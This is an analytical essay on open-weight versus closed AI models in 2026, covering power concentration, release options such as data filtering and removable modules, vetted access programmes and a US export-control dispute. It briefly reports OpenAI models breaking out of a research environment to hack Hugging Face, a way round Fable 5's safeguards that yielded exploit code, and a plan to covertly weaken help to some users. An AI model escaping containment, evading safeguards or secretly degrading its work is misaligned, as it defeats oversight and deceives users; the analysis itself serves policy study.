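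The two sides also made different forecasts about cost. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their scheme relied on training remaining expensive, and that governments should focus more on how models are used if millions of people could train them. Costs have since risen. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Regulators therefore have fewer developers to watch than Howard expected, which makes licensing easier to enforce and the concentration he feared more likely. His advice to take time over regulation now looks less sound. He supported it with a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2043 below 1%.

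### Limiting the leading company's own research

Anthropic gave Howard a concrete example in June 2026, when it announced that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help to people developing frontier language models. The announcement was in the model's system card, the document describing the model and its safeguards, and Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Users would not see when the safeguards altered their requests or the model's behaviour. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski thought the company's deeper mistake was to assume that the decision was its own to make.

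Howard responded with a proposal for anyone who wants to slow the use of AI to improve AI. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing and that no company could build a dangerous lead. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but he argued that a company that does should start with its own staff.

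The claim about the frontier is too strong, because a close rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rival would then lead and have to stop, and the company it had overtaken could use the new model in turn. Progress would continue, with a different company making each advance. The proposal is better as a limit on power, because it stops the leader from compounding its lead. But it would be hard to enforce, since outsiders can't see what a company does with its own models, and the company could fall back on a slightly older one. It also does not require anyone to publish weights. If outsiders could use the top model through a service on equal terms, they would gain much of the research advantage Howard wants them to have.

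### Competition and dependence

Microsoft's July 2026 letter defending open weights had 235 company signatures by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Most of the letter is about competition and dependence, though its argument about attackers and defenders got the most attention.

The signatories say that published models let start-ups, universities and public agencies build products without training a model themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. A firm can run a small specialised model for routine work and pay for the best closed model only when necessary. Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, so they compete on price and service. Customers can keep their own data, adapt the model and move their work to another supplier if they are dissatisfied. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of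 failure for the organisations that depend on it.

Events the previous month had shown how such a failure can happen. The US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the interruption lasted nearly three weeks and traces it to a disagreement between the company and the White House over how serious a security flaw was. A British business using the model lost access even though it had no part in the dispute. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that the British government then began to assess how much losing access to American frontier models would harm the country.

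Accidents inside a closed laboratory can also harm outsiders. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. The programmer antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen the same way, inside a frontier laboratory testing a new model. Open weights would not prevent such accidents, since developers have to test a model before publishing it.

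The argument about single points of failure is right about access, since nobody can switch off every copy of Kimi K3 at once. It is weaker about defects. If thousands of organisations build on K3, a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and Moonshot cannot repair them all. Those organisations can avoid this shared weakness only by using several different models, which they can also do with closed ones.

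### Who gains from the argument

Most of the prominent signatories would profit from what they recommend. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sell chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave rent out computing, and Hugging Face distributes models. When the model is free, customers have more to spend on running it. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) suggests that NVIDIA also benefits if many firms train models and none grows large enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, acknowledges his own interest, since his research relies on open models. Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their best models closed. Signing required little of them, because the letter opposes restrictions but doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

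Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the open-weights letter. Axios reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A free model of similar quality would put pressure on its prices. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) points out that Amazon signed despite being Anthropic's largest investor. Even owners of the same company can therefore have opposing interests.

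Yet Anthropic agreed with much of the economic case. In its reply, Dario Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". His admission is better evidence for these claims than the signatures, because his company had the most to lose.

### What people can do with their own copy

For some users, the main benefit of having a model's weights is privacy. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, which a law firm or clinic may be unable to accept. Mishcon de Reya lists analyzing sensitive data and other regulated work among the legitimate uses of open models. Someone who runs a model on their own machine does not have to trust an operator's promises about storage or worry that a court will order the operator to hand over records.

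A private copy of a model also stays the same unless its owner changes it. The operator of a hosted model can alter it, retire it or change its price, and a company that has tested its product with one version may find that the next behaves differently. In a June 2026 essay, which Noqta (2026) summarises, the security researcher Niels Provos argued that open weights let users fix the exact version, record the model's complete reasoning for auditors, and keep working whatever a government orders. For example, an insurer that has to explain in November why it rejected a claim in March can run the same model again. However, the model's faults also remain until its owner addresses them.

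Scientists need a model's weights for work they cannot do through a chat window. To find out how a model represents a fact, a researcher may record its intermediate numbers, change some of them and see how the answer changes. To study whether safety training lasts, the researcher has to train the model further. Other scientists can repeat these experiments only if they have the same model. Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research". Anderljung and colleagues also credited them with making academic work on large models practical and helping the public hold developers to account.

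Still, a customer who rents K3 from a cloud company sends that company every question and depends on it to keep the service running, so only those who can run the model themselves get the full benefits.

### The memory a large model needs

The memory that Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need depends on how precisely the computer stores each one. Developers often use 16 bits per weight in training and reduce this to about 4 for running the model, with some loss of accuracy. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights take up

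2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes, at 4 bits, and

2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits.

NVIDIA's H200, an accelerator chip built for this kind of calculation, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights alone would fill 10 H200s at 4 bits per weight and 40 at 16 bits. The file that Moonshot published is 1.56 terabytes, which needs 12 H200s. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, and operators commonly buy accelerators in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers.

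The table compares K3 with smaller models at 4 bits per weight, again before working memory. The gaming cards have 24 gigabytes each.

| Model | Weights | Memory | Gaming cards | 141 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70b | 70 billion | 35 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 54.5 GB | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 1,400 GB | 59 | 10 |

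A home computer with one good gaming card can therefore hold a model of up to about 48 billion weights, though somewhat fewer in practice. Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop in November 2026. Enthusiasts can work with larger models. In 2024, Willison noted that Howard's team had released software for fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on two gaming cards. Willison reports in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that when Meta published Llama 4, Howard said even the smaller version was too big for two such cards, but that it might suit Apple's desktop computers because they can have far more memory. K3 has more than 25 times as many weights as the smaller Llama 4.

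The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real delay might be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. The estimate predates K3 and the big advances in hacking of spring 2026, so it is only a rough guide today. By comparison, Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Someone running a model at home is probably several months further behind than someone with a cluster.

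Many organisations have more resources than a home user but fewer than a frontier laboratory. Renting 16 accelerators costs about $420,000 a year, assuming $3 an hour for each. A hospital group, a university or a medium-sized company could pay that and share the cluster among its staff. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and $1 billion would rent about 2,400 such clusters for a year. Publishing K3 therefore increased the number of organisations with independent control of a near-frontier model from a handful to perhaps thousands, which is a real dispersal of power even though it excludes nearly all individuals.

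Individuals benefit indirectly because they can choose between competing hosts. This protection depends on how strong the competition is, and it would disappear if a government made the same demand of every host its citizens can reach.

### Control that stays where it was

*Open (For Business)* (2023), by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, is the best-known case against expecting much from openness. It accepts that people can inspect, reuse and extend an open model. But building and running AI at scale also takes computing power, data, skilled labour and access to customers, and a few large companies control much of these. Openness can even strengthen them. Meta and Google, for instance, gave away PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software that most developers used to build models. Outsiders then learned to work the companies' way and improved the tools at their own expense,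 and the companies could easily absorb the results.

Amodei made a similar point about computing power in August 2026. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of the law, and that open weights only "shift the concentration somewhat" towards whoever has the most chips. If a university has 16 accelerators and a cloud company has a million, both can download K3, but the company can run 62,500 copies for every one the university runs. The number of copies matters greatly when the task is to send agents to search for software flaws or test possible drugs. Amodei has an interest in this argument because his own company is one of the frontier laboratories he describes. The arithmetic still holds, but openness still matters because the university would have no copy if the weights were closed.

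Reaching customers is a separate source of power. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) expects control to move to the software around the model, which determines what the model can see, remember and do. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter. He compares the situation to that of farmers who own their tractors but need the manufacturer's permission to repair the software. A company could run an open model and still be unable to leave its supplier, because the supplier's software holds years of the company's instructions and records. He advises developers to keep this data in a portable format and have a second model ready.

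Krikorian also cites Mozilla's finding that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. On those figures, closed models earn roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work. Customers pay less for open models, but this leaves open developers with less revenue to train the next ones, which makes it harder for them to catch up. Artzi points out that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time but can't contribute a billion dollars' worth of chips and electricity. That money has to come from a chip company, a cloud company or the Chinese state, each of which has its own reasons for paying and can stop.

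Konwinski, who wants a more open frontier, agrees that publishing weights is not enough. He proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and governments would pool money, computing power and staff. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to methods those laboratories overlook. The commons would address the shortage that Widder, West and Whittaker describe, which publishing weights alone does not. It would still have to decide which of its models to publish.

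### Which kinds of concentration a release reduces

Publishing a model is most effective at reducing control over a model that already exists. The developer can no longer cut off a customer, read its questions, change the product without notice or charge whatever it likes. A government can no longer take the model away from every user by giving an order to one company. Users of Fable 5 experienced this dependence on a single company in June 2026. An open model of similar ability would have spared those who could run it themselves or find a host that the order did not cover.

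Openly releasing a model does much less to spread control of the developer's next model than of the released one. The developer still controls the next model, and the release does not redistribute chips, customers or the software people use to access AI.

Open release does least to address the danger that worried Howard most, that a company would use its private models to build better ones. Open-weight models trail the best released closed models by about three months. If the leader's models speed up its research, it can extend its lead during those months, no matter how many people run older models. Only the leader could change this, by publishing its best model, but that release would also add the most risk of misuse because attackers could not already download anything comparable.

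A developer deciding whether to publish a model or host it should therefore count only the harm from concentrated control that publishing would remove. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of danger, hosting was worth 13 more than publishing before counting this harm. If the harm is 20 but publishing would remove only half of it, publishing gains 10, and hosting is still worth 3 more.

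## Choosing between full release, a limited release and supervised access

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them on its own machines. In 2023, Seger and colleagues asked whether a developer could provide each of three benefits people expect from open models (outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI) at less risk. They recommended releasing some models in stages, giving researchers and auditors more access than the public gets, and bringing more people into decisions about AI.

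This approach is promising because people want different things from a model. A clinic may want to keep patient records on site, a scientist may want to see the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and a security team may want abilities that the developer blocks in the public version. Only the clinic clearly needs its own copy of the weights. A developer can therefore ask how much control each group needs, starting with the options that give users the most control.

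### Filtering the training data

If a developer publishes the weights in full, the only lasting protections are those built into the weights. Users can quickly undo trained refusals, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Filtering, in which the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge in the first place.

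In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch. They drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, and a program searched all the training text for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest, while a milder version sent some of them to a small classifier that could distinguish hazardous from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

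On the harder version of a biology test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they matched unfiltered models on general knowledge. Their protection lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as earlier protections withstood. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles did not weaken this protection, though it quickly undid the best alternative. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

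The filter does not stop a model from using knowledge that a user supplies, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. That may matter less than it seems, since someone who has found the right passage can read it without a model. But none of the defences held against a combination of attacks. The result also may not carry over, because the tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, and because Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models.

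Filtering training data is well suited to removing precise knowledge that few documents contain, but it does not reliably stop a model from producing abusive text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to help with hacking, where attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge.

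OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The altered version of gpt-oss still outscored human experts on the written biology test, and Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so outsiders can't easily tell what went wrong.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computing. Getting that text may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology material and tests they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to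 assemble. Filtering therefore protects much better against amateurs than against trained biologists who know what to collect.

Filtering training data protects specialised biology models less well than models trained on prose. Protein language models learn from protein sequences, and developers usually publish their weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with up to 3 billion weights, on data without viral proteins. This made the largest ones clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while they stayed about as good with other proteins. But further training restored the lost ability for about $80 or less.

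Legitimate users lose whatever the filter removes, so a vaccine researcher may find the model useless. Finer filters reduce this loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

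A government could also filter training data to keep a model from learning about a massacre or a banned political party. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, warns that filtering makes it possible to suppress chosen information. Outside developers could easily remove the official line on Taiwan from Qwen, probably because the model had already learned the facts. Adding facts that were never in a model's training data would be harder, so a filter that is more difficult to undo is also more useful for censorship.

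### Keeping a risky ability in a removable part

The companies AE Studio and Anthropic have developed GRAM, a method that keeps risky knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model for each risky subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but in the main experiment the rest of the model learned from them only about half the time. The knowledge collects mainly in the module, so deleting it leaves a model much like one trained on data with the virology filtered out.

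The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models with up to 5 billion weights. It performed about as well as filtering. It also needs much less training when a developer wants several versions of a model. With four modules that the developer can switch on or off separately, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions, while filtering would take 16 runs.

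Developers will not label all their training data correctly. When the researchers labelled only half of it, the GRAM model without its modules was as good at the deleted subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data was as good as an ordinary model after 85%. GRAM therefore removed more of the knowledge than filtering did when labels were missing, but much of it remained.

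The developer could delete the dangerous modules and openly release the rest, while approved virologists used the complete model through a service. Amodei called this research promising in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights. This approach would give the public a nearly complete model that nobody could take away, though the developer would still control the most sensitive abilities.

The method is at an early stage. Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. They tested whether further training could restore a deleted ability, but used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that more training would partly restore it. A module also cannot separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge. If breaking into a network and securing it require the same skills, deleting the module removes both abilities.

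### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to make later training less effective. Most methods for this alter a finished model. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers tested these methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps of further training.

Protection works better when it starts during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, once every 50 steps, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. Undoing the protection in a model of about 1 billion weights took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. For their smallest model the factor was only 3, so the method seems to become more effective as models grow. It also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine.

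Undoing the protection took only 2.09 million tokens of training, about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20.6 billion the model had originally trained on. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest test.

*TamperBench* (2026) points out that these results are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. As of late 2026, filtering and tamper-resistant training can make misuse harder for amateurs, but a developer should not rely on them to justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without them.

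### Publishing a weaker model, or publishing later

A developer that worries about releasing its best model can publish a smaller or older one. OpenAI, for example, released the open model gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Users of a weaker open model get their own copy but not the newest abilities. A smaller model is not necessarily safer, because it can run on many more machines. Waiting to publish a model until it is older gives its developer months to watch how people use it and gives software makers time to fix the flaws it can find.

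In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, for example from its own testers to selected companies, then to a public service, and finally to anyone who wants the weights. At each step it learns how people use the model while it can still decide not to go further. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety tests, according to the Centre for Future Generations. A staged release makes users wait, and it requires the developer to stay free to change its plans. Moonshot made such a change awkward by promising a release date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when it launched the model.

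A developer could also let customers fine-tune the model through a service before publishing the weights, because ordinary use of a public service reveals little about what people would do with them. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would usually leave the data customers train on unrestricted at this stage, in order to see realistic misuse. That is sensible only if the developer watches closely and keeps the altered models on its own machines.

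Engineers have also looked for ways to release only part of a model. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. This can help keep the user's data private, but exchanging information between the two computers for every word slows the model down. Nobody yet knows how large the withheld part must be to stop an attacker from rebuilding it. Another idea is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only with the developer's help. Existing techniques can handle models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

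### Licences and verified downloads

A licence can forbid military work, limit commercial use or require companies that host the model to keep its filters on. These terms restrain organisations that a lawsuit could hurt, such as hospitals and cloud companies, but do little against deliberate misuse. A fraudster who already risks prison will not worry about breach of contract, and a developer can hardly sue a foreign army. Honest users also have to pay lawyers to interpret the terms.

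Release conditions are more useful for the largest models, because most users need a host to run them. A developer could require each host to check its customers and watch for abuse. To enforce this, the developer has to recognise its model after others have altered it. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can indicate whether two models were trained independently, which would help to identify a disguised copy.

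Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download some frontier models, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Each recipient gets everything a full release would provide, but the developer has to trust all of them to protect the model file. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18%, and with 500 it is over 99%. This approach therefore suits a small group of recipients, or a model whose leak would be unfortunate but not disastrous.

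### Research and fine-tuning through a service

With supervised access, the weights stay on the operator's machines. Researchers can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can experiment on the model but not copy it. If the operator permits it, they can do much of the scientific work that now requires open weights, including testing the model without its safeguards.

With supervised access, researchers need the operator's permission, and the operator can see their experiments. The operator may also retire the model before anyone has repeated those experiments. The greatest weakness is that a company can turn away researchers who are likely to criticise it. To prevent this, somebody other than the company would have to choose the researchers.

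Businesses often need to adapt a model more than they need to study it. In a fine-tuning service, a customer sends examples of the work it wants done, and the operator trains a version of the model on them and runs it for the customer. This way, a law firm can adapt a model to its own contracts without buying chips. The operator can inspect the examples and test the new version before anyone uses it. But the firm has to hand over its documents and cannot take the model to another supplier.

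The inspection can also miss harmful training data that looks harmless. Casper and colleagues list reliable detection as an open problem for these services. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards too, so an operator has to test every customer's version, even if it trusts the customer.

### Checking who gets sensitive abilities

Security teams need some of the abilities that make a model dangerous. An operator can give these abilities to people it has vetted and keep them from everyone else. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

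By 2 June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, which had to meet its security requirements. CyberScoop reports that they were in 15 countries. These numbers are good evidence that a model can help defenders without an open release, but they don't include how many flaws the partners fixed or how many users installed the fixes.

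Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself. In April the website Tech Jack Solutions complained that the criteria were opaque and that security teams outside the programme had no published way to join. Anthropic has since made the rules clearer. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a Cyber Verification Program, expanded on 6 October, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to the company's most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block security work. Glasswing's members move to a level called Specialized Access.

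Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, has the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but lacks its safeguards for hacking and biology. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three ways to get access: the security programme, a similar programme for the life sciences, and Claude Security, a product for large customers. An organisation that does general software or office work can't get Mythos through any of them, even if it can afford Mythos, which costs the same per token as Fable.

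OpenAI started a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. At its launch, individuals could verify their identity online and companies could request access for whole teams. This made it open to ordinary security workers whom Anthropic would not have invited to Glasswing. But an identity check doesn't show what people intend to do, so a programme with broad admission has to rely more on monitoring its users.

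Limiting the number of users reduces the risk even if the checks catch nobody. In the earlier example, a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using a model for mass murder. Cutting their number to 10,000 lowers the yearly risk from 63% to about 1%. The operator can also monitor those 10,000 and ban any who misuse the model. This advantage shrinks as the programme grows, or if criminals steal an approved user's account. Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. In June 2026, Anthropic needed US government clearance to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*).

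Small companies without security staff, volunteers who maintain minor programs and independent researchers are the most likely to be left out. Yet the attacks of autumn 2026 succeeded mainly against poorly protected organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to offer the model through other companies' security products. A small firm that buys one of those products could then benefit from the model without passing a check itself.

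### Tiers, and the fear of staying behind

Özcan and colleagues combine several of these options in *Beyond the Binary*, completed in July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026. They want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could remain open. For a frontier model above a danger threshold, approved researchers might download the weights and others might use a sandbox. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. DeepSeek's tiers, by contrast, depend mainly on how a model compares with other models.

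The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer that wants to publish. AI Frontiers puts it on those who want to restrict, and warns that precaution will keep open models behind the frontier. In steps, the objection is:

1. Nobody fully understands the risks of a new frontier model when its developer finishes it.
2. If uncertainty is enough reason to withhold the weights, the developer will withhold them.
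3. By the time people understand the risks, a newer model has taken its place at the frontier.
4. So the public will never have open weights at the frontier.

This is a serious objection, and Özcan and colleagues partly concede it. They expect that some models may become too capable to release openly in any safe form, which would leave most of the world without access to them. How much the delay matters depends on the use. A clinic that summarises patient notes can probably manage with last year's model, but that model may not be enough for a company whose rival has this year's, or for a security team whose attackers have it. Supervised access can help the security team, but the company would still depend on an operator that might also be its competitor.

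The delay was only about three months in late 2026, partly because developers follow different policies, and it would probably grow if they all adopted strict tiers. Since AI Frontiers would accept independent tests before release, the two sides disagree mostly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Publishing after a fixed delay seems reasonable if defenders could deal with the danger in a few months, but an inconclusive test is a good reason to keep the weights closed if the danger could cause a pandemic.

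The table applies these considerations to six kinds of model.

| Kind of model | Main risk | Suitable option | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than existing open-weight models in every dangerous field, and no easier to run | Little that attackers cannot already do | Full release | Small additions to risk can accumulate |
| Strong general model with some knowledge of hazardous biology | An amateur gets help with a biological weapon | Filter the data or delete the module, test an altered version, then release if the result is acceptable | Further training can restore the knowledge |
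| Would become the best open-weight model at hacking | Attackers find flaws before software makers fix them | Identity-checked access first, a public service next, and the weights once fixes are widespread | Many organisations install fixes late |
| Specialised biology model trained on viruses | A trained biologist designs a dangerous virus | A sandbox for approved laboratories | Laboratories depend on the operator |
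| Could help cause a pandemic, with no defence expected for years | Mass death | Supervised access only | One company keeps control for a long time |
| Former frontier model that open-weight models have since matched | Users depend on the developer | Publish the weights | The developer may have no commercial reason to do so |

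## Checking the companies and governments that keep control

The operator of a closed model can refuse access to critics as easily as to criminals, so someone has to oversee the operator. Governments are the obvious candidates, but they can use the same power against people they dislike, so they need oversight too.

### The regress of guardians

In steps, the problem is:

1. Whoever controls a powerful model can abuse that control, so they need an overseer.
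2. The overseer may be corrupt, careless or badly informed, so it needs an overseer too.
3. The same is true of every further overseer.
4. Nobody has an endless supply of overseers, so the last one answers to no one.

Hurwicz (2007) begins his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, with two old views on whether guardians need guarding. The Roman poet Juvenal suggested that a husband who sets guards over his wife cannot trust the guards either. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought that modern leaders clearly need oversight, but that Juvenal was too pessimistic about whether it can work.

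He showed that the chain of guards can form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched. Elections can have the same effect. If the officials who enforce a law are corrupt and their elected supervisors ignore the corruption, citizens can vote the supervisors out.

A circle of guards works only if breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, which is how Hurwicz defines successful enforcement. Suppose an official would gain 10 by abusing a power and lose 50 if exposed. The official has a selfish reason to behave only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. Each guard therefore has to know what the next one is doing and be able and willing to punish it. Hurwicz adds that an institution needs money and legal authority as well as information.

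Guards can also collude. In Hurwicz's example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, which also advanced their own careers. Hurwicz also had some faith in "intervenors", his term for people with the power to stop an abuse and the principles to do it, though he thought they were rare.

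Several overseers can be little better than one if they share a source of information. Three overseers who each miss half of all abuses will together miss about one in eight if their misses are independent, but half if they all rely on the same report from the company.

### Eighteen days of export controls

For hosted AI, the company watches its users, the government watches the company, and courts, voters and the press watch the government. A US government order strained this arrangement in June 2026.

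On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of security partners. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

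The alarm began at Amazon, where researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

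By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, prompt warning of serious ways around the safeguards, and staff and computing power for government tests.

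### What each side said

The administration said it feared that hostile users would get past Fable's safeguards and gain access to its hacking abilities. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that this was about to happen. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company had resisted. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model.

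Anthropic had given officials some reason to worry. In April it had announced that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, and Fable differed from that model's successor only in its safeguards. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought the company bore some responsibility for any overreaction because it had lobbied harder than anyone for governments to take the dangers seriously.

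Anthropic replied that Amazon had found a narrow weakness that exposed no special capabilities. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It warned that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

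Anthropic had the stronger argument on marginal risk. Taking Fable away denied attackers very little if they could get the same help from Kimi K2.7. Anthropic made that comparison itself, but CyberScoop also judged the abilities in Amazon's report to be well short of cutting-edge. Officials may have worried more about what the next weakness would let attackers do, which no test of this one could show. A ban on foreigners was still an odd response, because an American criminal could use Amazon's technique just as well. The government seems to have chosen the ban because it fit the law available.

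### The law behind the order

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so lawyers had to guess at the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends these "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chipmaking equipment to China.

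Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later identified two grounds in the letter. One was a power in the act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

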